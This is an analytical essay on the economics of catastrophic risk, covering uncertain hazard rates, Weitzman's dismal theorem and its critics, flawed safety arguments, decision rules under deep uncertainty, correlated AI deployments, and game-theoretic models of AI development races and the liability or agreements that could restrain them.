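At a certain hazard of 0.505%, the chance of lasting 1,000 years would be only 0.6%.

The equivalent rate falls over time because survival is evidence that the hazard is low. A society that faces a 1% annual hazard has less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries, so one that survives that long almost certainly faces the lower rate. If the society survives, the probability that it faces the lower rate rises from 50% at the start to 73% after a century and 99% after five. Over very long periods, the equivalent rate therefore approaches 0.01%.

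The economist Martin Weitzman used the same reasoning to argue that governments should discount the far future at the lowest plausible interest rate. If the rate will be either 1% or 5% forever, with equal chances, the average discount factor for a benefit in 200 years corresponds to a rate of about 1.3%. The economist Christian Gollier pointed out that averaging what an investment would grow to, instead of what a future benefit is worth today, gives a rate of about 4.7%. Most economists who joined the debate accepted something like Weitzman's conclusion, though they disagree about why it holds. This puzzle doesn't arise with hazard rates, because the average of the survival probabilities is the probability of surviving.

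Uncertainty about the background hazard can greatly increase the full cost of a policy that adds a one-off risk. Without pure time preference, a society whose annual hazard is known to be 0.505% can expect to last another 198 years. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, which has the same average, the society can expect to last 5,050 years, so the policy puts about 25 times as much at risk. At a discount rate of 2%, the uncertainty puts only about 4% more at risk, because discounting already gives little weight to the distant future.

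If the policy itself creates the hazard, uncertainty about the hazard's size slightly lowers the expected loss. The policy in the earlier example adds 5 units of welfare a year to society's 100, discounted at 2%. It gains 224 units if the annual hazard is 0.01% and loses 1,500 if it is 1%. If the two hazards are equally likely, the expected loss is 638 units, compared with 808 if the calculation uses the average hazard.

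### An uncertain one-off risk

Now suppose the policy carries a one-off risk of catastrophe that is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. Society takes the whole risk at once, so it can't first learn about the probability by surviving part of the risk. The chance of catastrophe is therefore the average of the two, 5.05%, and an analyst who uses expected values should count all of it against the policy, with no discount for uncertainty about the probability.

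If estimates of 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be right, their average is about 5%. Dismissing the 10% as speculative would therefore understate the risk fiftyfold. Choosing 1%, because it is ten times the low estimate and a tenth of the high one, would understate it fivefold. Even if the low estimate were nine times as likely to be right as the high one, the average would be 1.09%, about eleven times the low estimate.

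The policy that adds 5 units a year breaks even at a one-off risk of about 4.8%. At 5.05% it fails narrowly, with an expected loss of 15 units. But there is a 50% chance that the true risk is 0.1%, in which case the policy is well worth adopting.

### The dismal theorem

An analyst can count a catastrophe's average cost against a policy only if that average is finite. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that some catastrophes may have an infinite expected cost. This "dismal theorem" concerns the present and a future roughly two centuries away. It assumes that losses have no known limit, that extra consumption becomes ever more valuable as people get poorer, and that people must use a finite amount of evidence to estimate how widely future outcomes could vary.

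Suppose the logarithm of future consumption, y, follows a bell curve. If people know how wide the curve is, the probability of terrible outcomes falls faster than their severity grows, so the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite. If people have to estimate the width, they must average over many possible curves, some of them very wide. The averaged curve looks almost the same in the middle but has a "fat tail", meaning the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially.

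If y is the logarithm of consumption and η is the elasticity of marginal utility, an extra unit of consumption is worth e^(−ηy). As y falls, this value grows exponentially, while the probability shrinks only as a power of |y|. Their product grows without limit, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite. More evidence makes the tail of the distribution thinner, but the expected value stays infinite however much evidence is collected.

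Taken literally, this would mean society should give up almost everything today for a little more consumption in the future. Weitzman didn't recommend that. He put a floor under consumption and tied its level to the value society places on its own survival. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is then finite, but it rises without limit as the value of survival rises. In Weitzman's example, a society with an elasticity of 2 faces a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. If survival is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption, people would give up 83% of their consumption to remove the danger. By the same formula, they would give up 33% if survival is worth 100 times a year's consumption and 5% if it is worth ten times.

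### The replies of Pindyck and Nordhaus

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, objected that an extra unit of consumption may be enormously valuable to someone close to death, but not infinitely so. If its value has an upper limit, its expected value is finite however fat the tail. A thin-tailed distribution can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, because it may assign more probability to moderately bad outcomes.

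Pindyck compared two distributions of global warming that both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 20°C is 1.7% with the fat tail and 0.0045% with the thin one. Consumption falls by half at 1°C and by 91% at 10°C, a much harsher assumption than in standard climate models. With an elasticity of 2, Pindyck's formulas give the following expected values for an extra unit of consumption, where 1 is its value without warming:

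| Fall in consumption beyond which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 95% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 99% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 99.9% | 13.0 | 298 |

The thin tail justifies more in the top row, as Pindyck argued. But the table also supports Weitzman's warning that replacing infinity with a large number would leave a result that depends on limits nobody understands. With a thin tail, raising the limit on lost consumption above 95% hardly changes the answer, but with a fat tail, raising it from 99% to 99.9% makes the answer almost five times as large. Weitzman's method gives limits of 99% and 99.9% if survival is worth 100 and 1,000 times a year's consumption, respectively.

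Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, made a similar objection using the example of an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption were infinitely bad, society should pay that much however small the chance of a collision. Nordhaus added that a fat tail makes the expected loss infinite only if it is fat enough relative to people's aversion to risk. If the chance of consumption falling below a fraction c of its normal level shrinks in proportion to c^a, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite as long as a is greater than the elasticity.

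Nordhaus estimated a from large falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got about 4.2 for all the large falls and about 2.4 for those of more than 70%. Taking 3 as typical, Nordhaus concluded that the theorem would require an elasticity of at least 4, higher than economists normally find. That threshold appears to be too high by 1, because the draft's condition applies to the probability density while its estimates are of the cumulative probability. An elasticity of 3 would then be enough, which is within the usual range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck gives. National disasters are also weak evidence about extinction, since none threatened everyone.

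Nordhaus also tried to put an upper limit on the loss itself. Antarctic ice cores suggest that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C, and a firm limit of this kind would rule out the theorem's result. Weitzman had already argued that a limit on temperature would not help much, because nobody knows how much harm such temperatures would do.

Nordhaus's most useful point for judging a policy is that Weitzman's model doesn't include a policy choice. If society's choice doesn't change the probability of the worst outcomes, they should not affect that choice, just as background risk cancels out when options are compared, so a fat tail counts against a policy only to the extent that the policy makes the tail worse.

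If the value of survival is finite, the full cost of a policy that might cause extinction is finite too, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If an analyst sets that value at infinity, every option with any risk of extinction has an infinite expected cost, and the calculation can't rank them. In practice, even a finite total may depend heavily on the most extreme cases. Nordhaus suggests a check, using the example of how far from a fault line people should be allowed to build. Planners could work out the best distance for earthquakes that happen once a century, then include rarer and rarer ones. If the distance levels off, they can use it. If it keeps growing, the calculation has no stable answer, and reporting a single figure is misleading.

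An estimate can converge and still depend largely on unlikely outcomes. *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (2018) reports the economist John Quiggin's estimate that about half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change comes from outcomes with a probability of 5% or less. In an exchange with Nordhaus and Pindyck, Weitzman (2011) later played down the formal theorem, saying he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular mathematics. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

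### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A very small calculated risk raises a different problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a scientific report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The probability that matters is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

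Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone at one in a billion. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall risk is just over one in a million. With 8.2 billion people alive, expected deaths rise from about 8 to about 8,200. At $11.8 million per life, the expected cost rises from about $97 million to about $97 billion, almost all of it from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

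Serious mistakes happen more often than one time in a billion. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1–1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Experts also leave things out of their models. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4–8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out reactions involving one form of lithium.

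The safety case for the collider at Brookhaven had a flaw of this kind. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since nobody would be here to observe its destruction. Their corrected analysis still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument by Dar's group, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

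A flawed argument could also overstate the risk, if the estimate is a moderate one such as the 5% or 10% that AI researchers gave for existential risk from AI. But an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, and it can be too low by far more. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies the argument to the courts, mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. A probability that small is practically nothing compared with the chance that somebody has made a mistake.

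The weak point in this method is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. The answer depends almost entirely on that chance, and Ord and colleagues accept that nobody really knows it. If it were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the overall risk in the example would be two in a billion, only double the report's figure. Most dangers that nobody has disproved aren't real, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't by itself make a disaster likely.

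The method also doesn't forbid everything. Dropping a pencil could conceivably destroy the world, but so could not dropping it. There is no reason to think either is more likely, so the two possibilities cancel out. A collider that creates conditions rarely found on Earth is different, because people can describe how it might do harm.

The best remedy is to have several independent arguments that the risk is small, because the conclusion then fails only if all of them do. The main study of whether the Large Hadron Collider at CERN could create a dangerous black hole gave three. It argued first that any such black hole would quickly evaporate. If that was wrong, the black hole would probably keep an electric charge, and similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If that was wrong too, the survival of very dense stars showed that the black hole would grow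 too slowly to matter.

### Knightian uncertainty

Sometimes there may be no sound basis for any probability, a situation known as Knightian uncertainty. Freeman and Groom, in their 2026 review for the British Treasury, call discounting "toothless" in such cases, because calculating a present value requires expected benefits, which require probabilities. Their possible examples include catastrophic disruption from AI, nuclear war, extreme climate change and asteroid strikes. However, they warn that people have often claimed Knightian uncertainty to avoid estimates that are difficult but possible, and they advise the Treasury to accept the claim only in very limited cases.

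Asteroid strikes show why the warning is needed. Astronomers know a good deal about asteroids' orbits and how often large ones have hit the Earth, and Weitzman used asteroid strikes as an example of a danger whose probability is almost known. An AI catastrophe is a better example of an unknown probability, since there is no record of past cases. Even so, an analyst may be able to defend a range of probabilities, which is sometimes enough. The policy with a break-even risk of 4.8%, for example, would fail if everyone agreed that its one-off risk was between 6% and 30%, whatever the exact figure.

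The worst response to a risk that nobody can measure is to leave it out of the analysis. Omitting it treats its probability as zero, which someone who claims to know nothing about the probability can't justify.

### Minimax regret

Freeman and Groom mention minimax regret as an alternative. Regret is how much worse an option does than the best option would have done in the same circumstances. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which requires no probabilities.

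For the policy that adds 5 units a year, with a one-off risk of either 0.1% or 10%, the regrets are:

| | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the policy | 0 | 275 |
| Reject it | 245 | 0 |

Rejecting the policy has the smaller maximum regret, 245 against 275. But if the highest risk on the list were 9% instead of 10%, the maximum regret from adopting would fall to about 223 and the rule would favour adoption. The result doesn't depend on how likely the highest figure is, so a critic could reverse the decision just by adding a higher one to the list.

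The result of minimax regret also depends on how the analyst describes the circumstances. If they are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" instead of two levels of risk, adopting the policy could mean losing the whole future, worth 5,000 units, while rejecting it could mean losing at most 250. The rule would then reject the policy even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion. Freeman and Groom consider such techniques theoretically robust but very complex and "largely untested in practice". Minimax regret helps show how much could be lost with each choice, but it is a poor way to make the final decision when there is any evidence about which circumstances are more likely.

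### Risk ceilings

A government could instead set a maximum acceptable risk, as the regulator does in Gan's model of AI development. Ord and colleagues show how a ceiling might work for the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and there were 6.5 billion people, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be under 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought so low a figure would need a substantial argument to justify it, which the safety report didn't contain.

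With a ceiling, officials don't have to put a value on human survival in every appraisal, and the people who want to take a risk must show that it is small enough. But somebody still has to estimate the risk to know whether a project complies, and the government must say which estimate counts. If a project's risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, it would meet a 1% ceiling on the lower figure but exceed it on the average. A fixed ceiling also takes no account of benefits, so it could allow a pointless project with a small risk and block a valuable one with a slightly larger risk.

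### Keeping an option open

When a loss is irreversible and people can learn more about the risk, waiting has a value that analysts miss if they compare only adopting the policy now with never adopting it. Suppose ten years of free research would reveal whether the policy's one-off risk is 0.1% or 10%. Society could then adopt the policy only if the risk turned out to be low. If the two risks are equally likely and the discount rate is 2%, waiting is worth about 100 units today, compared with a loss of 15 from adopting the policy now and zero from rejecting it forever.

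Freeman and Groom note that options like this become more valuable as uncertainty grows. The Treasury's Green Book cautions that the analysis can give a false impression of accuracy because it requires probabilities, but Freeman and Groom reply that ordinary present values require them too. Rough probabilities are enough in this example, because waiting ten years beats both adopting now and rejecting forever as long as the chance that the risk is low is above zero and below about 86%.

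Waiting to learn the probability is not always best. If the policy's benefit were 10 units a year instead of 5, adopting it now would gain 222 units on average, and waiting would be better only if the probability became known within about five years. The method of learning it also has to be safer than the policy itself. Testing a contained AI system, as in Bostrom's model, might meet that condition, but deploying the system to learn the risk would not.

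The effects of delay can also be hard to reverse. Pindyck notes that greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, which favours acting early, while money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, which favours waiting. Weitzman adds that the climate takes centuries to respond fully, so by the time evidence of a catastrophe is clear, it may be too late to avoid it.

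## When risks are numerous, correlated or shared

Suppose humanity faces two independent risks of extinction, each of 10%. Its chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Removing one risk raises that chance by 9 percentage points, but removing both raises it by 19. If two agencies each estimated the benefit of removing one risk and took the other as given, their estimates would add up to only 18 points. The missing point is the 1% chance that both catastrophes would happen, in which case removing only one would save nobody. With two risks of 50%, removing one raises the chance of survival by 25 points and removing both raises it by 75.

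Appraising policies separately can also lead a government to approve too many dangerous ones. The policy that adds 5 units a year to society's 100 breaks even at a one-off risk of about 4.8%, so it narrowly passes at 4.5%. But if a government approved ten such policies with independent risks, expected welfare would fall to 150 × 0.955^10, or about 95 units a year, and the chance of catastrophe would be 37%. Expected welfare is highest with two policies, because each new policy also puts the benefits of the earlier ones at risk.

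### Choosing which catastrophes to prevent

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2014) found a similar problem with spending on prevention. In its model, consumption grows steadily except when a catastrophe permanently reduces it. Several types of catastrophe can strike, independently and more than once, and all of them leave survivors. The benefit of preventing one type is w, the largest share of consumption that people would give up forever to be rid of it. The cost is τ, the share they would have to give up forever. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, every type for which w is greater than τ is worth preventing.

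A simple case shows how this rule can fail. Suppose two threats each have a 0.5% chance a year of halving consumption. The discount rate for welfare is 2%, the elasticity of marginal utility is 2, and the economy doesn't grow. By Martin and Pindyck's formulas, people would give up to 33% of their consumption to remove either threat, but only 50% to remove both. If removing each threat costs 30% of consumption, each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But paying for both leaves people with 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of their consumption. That is a 51% sacrifice, slightly more than they would accept, so society should remove only one of the threats.

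If only one of these threats existed, people would give up 25% to remove it instead of 33%. When the elasticity is above 1, other threats make prevention more valuable, because a further loss hurts more if those threats may already have made people poor.

To find the best set of projects, Martin and Pindyck convert w and τ into changes in welfare. With η for the elasticity, these are

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

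The benefits then add up while the costs multiply, and society should choose the set of projects with the highest value of

(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s)

In one of their examples, preventing catastrophe 1 is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%. Preventing catastrophe 2 or 3 is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. At an elasticity of 2, the net gains are equal to the following permanent rises in consumption:

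| Catastrophes prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 1 and 2 | 39% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 37% |
| 2 and 3 | 41% |

Catastrophe 1 is the best one to prevent if society can prevent only one, but the best overall plan does not include preventing it. A government that started with the best single project and kept adding others while they helped would stop at 39%. To find the best plan, it generally has to compare every possible combination of projects.

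Martin and Pindyck also tried rough figures for seven real threats. At an elasticity of 2, society should prevent five of them. A climate catastrophe is not one of the five, even though people would give up 4.8% of consumption to prevent it and prevention would cost only 4%. At an elasticity of 4, preventing a climate catastrophe becomes worthwhile, but preventing bioterrorism and storms no longer does. Martin and Pindyck describe many of the inputs as speculative, so the example is better evidence that the projects interact than that any of them should go ahead.

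The interaction between projects disappears at an elasticity of 1, or if the projects are small and few. It can still matter when small projects are numerous. For example, if preventing each threat is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should prevent only about 17 threats at an elasticity of 2, however many there are.

The model also assumes that society makes a single permanent choice about each threat. Tsur and Zemel instead let society reduce several hazards gradually, so spending in any one year can be small. The threats still interact, because the value of the future depends on all of them. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2021) extends the analysis to deaths by converting them into an equivalent fall in consumption.

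### Repeated deployments with a common flaw

Risks may also share a cause. Suppose companies deploy 20 copies of the same AI system. Depending on whether its design is sound, each deployment carries either a 0.1% or a 10% risk of extinction, with equal odds. The chance of surviving all 20 is

½ × 0.999^20 + ½ × 0.9^20 = 55%

If each deployment instead carried an independent risk of 5.05%, the average, the chance of a catastrophe during the series would be 35%. An analyst who ignored the common cause would therefore overstate the danger of the whole series, although the risk of the first deployment is 5.05% either way.

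The common cause raises the chance of survival by concentrating failures in the worlds where the design is flawed. This helps only because extinction can happen just once. If each failure were a disaster with survivors, the expected number of disasters would be about one with or without the common cause, but the common cause would raise the chance of three or more from 8% to 16%. Several disasters in one world usually do more harm than the same number spread across different possible worlds, because the later ones strike people already made poorer by the earlier ones.

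As with an uncertain hazard rate, survival makes the lower risk more likely:

| Deployments survived | Chance that the design is sound | Risk of the next deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.05% |
| 5 | 63% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 74% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 89% | 1.2% |

Evidence that the design is sound builds up slowly. Even after 20 safe deployments, the next one is about 12 times as risky as it would be if the design were certainly sound. Deploying the copies one at a time makes the series safer only if a flaw would cause smaller accidents, which people could notice and act on, before it caused extinction.

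A safe record is also much weaker evidence about a more powerful system. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model a disaster that strikes, in effect, when technology crosses an unknown threshold. Surviving at one level shows that the threshold is higher, so staying there is safe, but the next step might still cross it. If the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of 100 steps, the risk of the first step is 1%, and after 50 safe steps the risk of the next is 2%. If every step carries the same risk, surviving earlier steps gives no information about the next one.

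### Why spreading a risk does not always reduce it

In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that governments need not add a premium for systematic risk to the discount rate for public projects, because taxpayers share the risk so widely. Suppose a project is equally likely to turn out £1 billion better or £1 billion worse than expected. If 500,000 people with incomes of £30,000 share the result, each gains or loses £2,000. At an elasticity of 1, each would pay about £67 to avoid the gamble, or £33 million in total. If 50 million people share it, each gains or loses £20 and would pay less than a penny to avoid the gamble, or about £0.3 million in total.

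Freeman and Groom list three conditions for the theorem:

- The government first receives all the benefits and pays all the costs, then passes on the net result through taxes.
- The project's returns are independent of what people's incomes would be without it.
- Each person's share of the returns shrinks towards zero as the population grows.

A catastrophe that kills everyone violates the last condition. A one-in-a-million chance of death is just as bad for each person in a country of 70 million as in a country of 7 million, so the total cost rises with the population instead of falling. It also violates the first condition, because a government can't bear its citizens' deaths for them and spread the loss through taxes.

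The condition about incomes, by contrast, might hold for a catastrophe that a project causes, because the catastrophe could be unrelated to how rich people would otherwise have been. But the condition fails for projects whose results depend on the state of the economy, including the protective projects for which Freeman and Groom recommend a discount rate of 1.5%.

Economists still disagree about the Arrow-Lind theorem. One respondent to Freeman and Groom's survey wrote, "HM Treasury clearly does not believe in Arrow-Lind, I do." Freeman and Groom treat the matter as empirical and conclude that the British government's projects are not diversified enough for the theorem to apply. Even someone who accepts the theorem for roads and hospitals has no reason to apply it to extinction.

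### A danger that a rival would create anyway

Suppose a developer is about to launch an AI system with a 10% risk of killing everyone. The self-caused risk of launching depends on what would happen if the developer held back:

- If a rival would certainly launch the same system on the same day, the self-caused risk is zero.
- If there is a 70% chance that the rival would launch it, the self-caused risk is 3 percentage points.
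- If the rival would launch it a year later, when safety research had cut the risk to 8%, the self-caused risk is 2 points.
- If the rival will launch a different system with its own independent 10% risk in any case, the self-caused risk is 9 points.

When each of two developers would certainly launch if the other didn't, neither one's decision adds any risk, even though the danger exists only because of them. For a government or treaty that could stop both, the self-caused risk is the full 10 points. The zero that applies to each developer therefore doesn't justify a regulator using zero.

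A developer who relies on this excuse also has to be right about how the rival will behave. If the rival is hurrying only because it expects to lose the race, holding back openly might persuade it to slow down. Launching could also push the rival to release a second dangerous system sooner. The risk the developer causes would then be greater than the risk from its own system.

### A race in which the shared loss cancels out

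*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* takes the assumption of a determined rival to its limit. Two developers can each launch AGI at a cost I. The launch is safe with probability π, and the leader then wins a prize V. If it fails, both developers lose D. When the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D

Subtracting the payoff of following from the payoff of leading leaves πV − I. The loss D cancels out, so a developer choosing only between leading and following will launch once V exceeds I/π, however bad the catastrophe would be. If V is also too small to cover the leader's own expected loss, the race is in what the paper calls the "suicide region".

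Suppose a launch costs 10 and has a 90% chance of being safe. The smallest prize that justifies it is:

| Comparison | If D = 1,000 | If D = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading instead of following | 11 | 11 |
| Launching instead of nobody launching, for the leader | 122 | 233 |
| Launching instead of nobody launching, for both developers together | 233 | 456 |

With a prize of 100 and a D of 1,000, the leader expects to lose 20, the follower expects to lose 100, and both would lose nothing if nobody launched. A larger D widens the suicide region because it raises the lower two rows and leaves the top row unchanged.

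This result depends on the rival being certain to launch an equally dangerous system. If the rival might hold back, waiting offers some chance of avoiding the catastrophe. In the same example, the developer should launch only if it thinks the rival is more than 20% likely to launch. If D is 2,000, the figure rises to 60%, so a worse catastrophe does deter the developer. The paper contrasts its result with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers choose whether to race at all and cooperation can be stable if the cost of a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first.

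The paper also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because it would only raise the developers' estimates of D. That follows if the rival is certain to launch, but a disaster might also make the rival less likely to do so.

If developers instead believe that their own systems are safer than their rivals', the shared loss no longer cancels, and it encourages them to race. For a developer that thinks its system is 90% safe and its rival's 85% safe, a shared loss D of 1,000 adds 50 to the value of going first. Two rivals can each believe their own system is safer, but at least one of them must be wrong.

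### A race that firms can stop

Fudenberg and Koh reach a less fatalistic result because the firms in their model can respond to each other. Two firms advance their technology at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. A firm earns more if its own technology is more advanced and less if its rival's is. The hazard depends on the more advanced technology and ends when both firms stop.

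If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither firm in the race goes beyond the point where the hazard rate equals the percentage rate at which further progress would raise its profits if its rival had stopped level with it. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and no longer want to continue. The leading firm goes at least as far as a firm whose rival never started.

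In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative cases, these limits are about 3.5 and 1.9 units of development. By their formulas, the chance of disaster is 78% at the upper limit and 44% at the lower one. Doubling the hazard at every level of technology lowers the upper limit to about 1.7 units. A greater hazard therefore shortens this race, whereas in the suicide region it does not affect when developers launch.

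Even the firm without a serious rival accepts a 44% risk, because it counts only its own profits. So stopping the race between firms would not by itself make their decisions safe enough for society.

Firms find it harder to coordinate on stopping when news of a rival's decision travels slowly. In another example, firms that can observe each other perfectly stop at once. But if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped (reading the model's time units as years), both may race until disaster. Coordination is also harder when firms doubt that their rivals are willing to stop. Suppose some firms would never stop, and news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9%, racing to disaster is the only stable outcome. If each puts the chance at 50%, the probability that two willing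 firms both race forever is at most about 4%.

These results assume that the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. If the danger continues after firms stop development, a high but constant hazard gives them no reason to stop, because they face it either way. They have a reason to stop only if further progress would increase the hazard.

### Liability, taxes and agreements

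Liability changes the race in the suicide region if it falls only on the developer that launches, because that loss doesn't cancel out. In the paper's model, a leader who must pay 2D after a failed launch would launch only when the two developers together expect to gain. But nobody could collect the money after an extinction. The paper therefore suggests that developers post collateral in advance and forfeit it if they launch without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong.

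The paper considers collateral of 2D impossible in practice, but its formula assumes that the leader pays only if a launch fails. If the leader had to pay whether or not the launch failed, a much smaller sum would have the same effect. In the example with a D of 1,000 and a 10% risk, that sum would be 200 instead of 2,000. Both figures cover only the two developers' losses. A charge that also covered everyone else's losses could be large enough to amount to a ban.

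A tax on added hazard, like Tsur and Zemel's, could work the same way, but the government must measure the hazard each launch adds relative to a world in which nobody launches. If it taxed each developer only for danger that its rival would not have created anyway, both might pay nothing.

Sharing the prize makes being first less important. In the example, the developers would wait as long as their joint interest requires only if the follower received at least about 48% of the prize.

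With an agreement, developers can compare launching with nobody launching. How much enforcement the agreement needs depends on the prize. If the prize is 100, a developer that breaks the agreement can expect to lose 20, so each needs only confidence that the other will comply. If the prize is 150, a developer that breaks it can expect to gain 25, even though the two together can expect to lose 75, so the agreement also needs penalties.

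Fudenberg and Koh quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Monitoring would help firms trust that others had stopped, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* warns that it could backfire late in a race, when a developer that sees its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system. The paper therefore recommends both monitoring developers and giving the loser a share of the prize.
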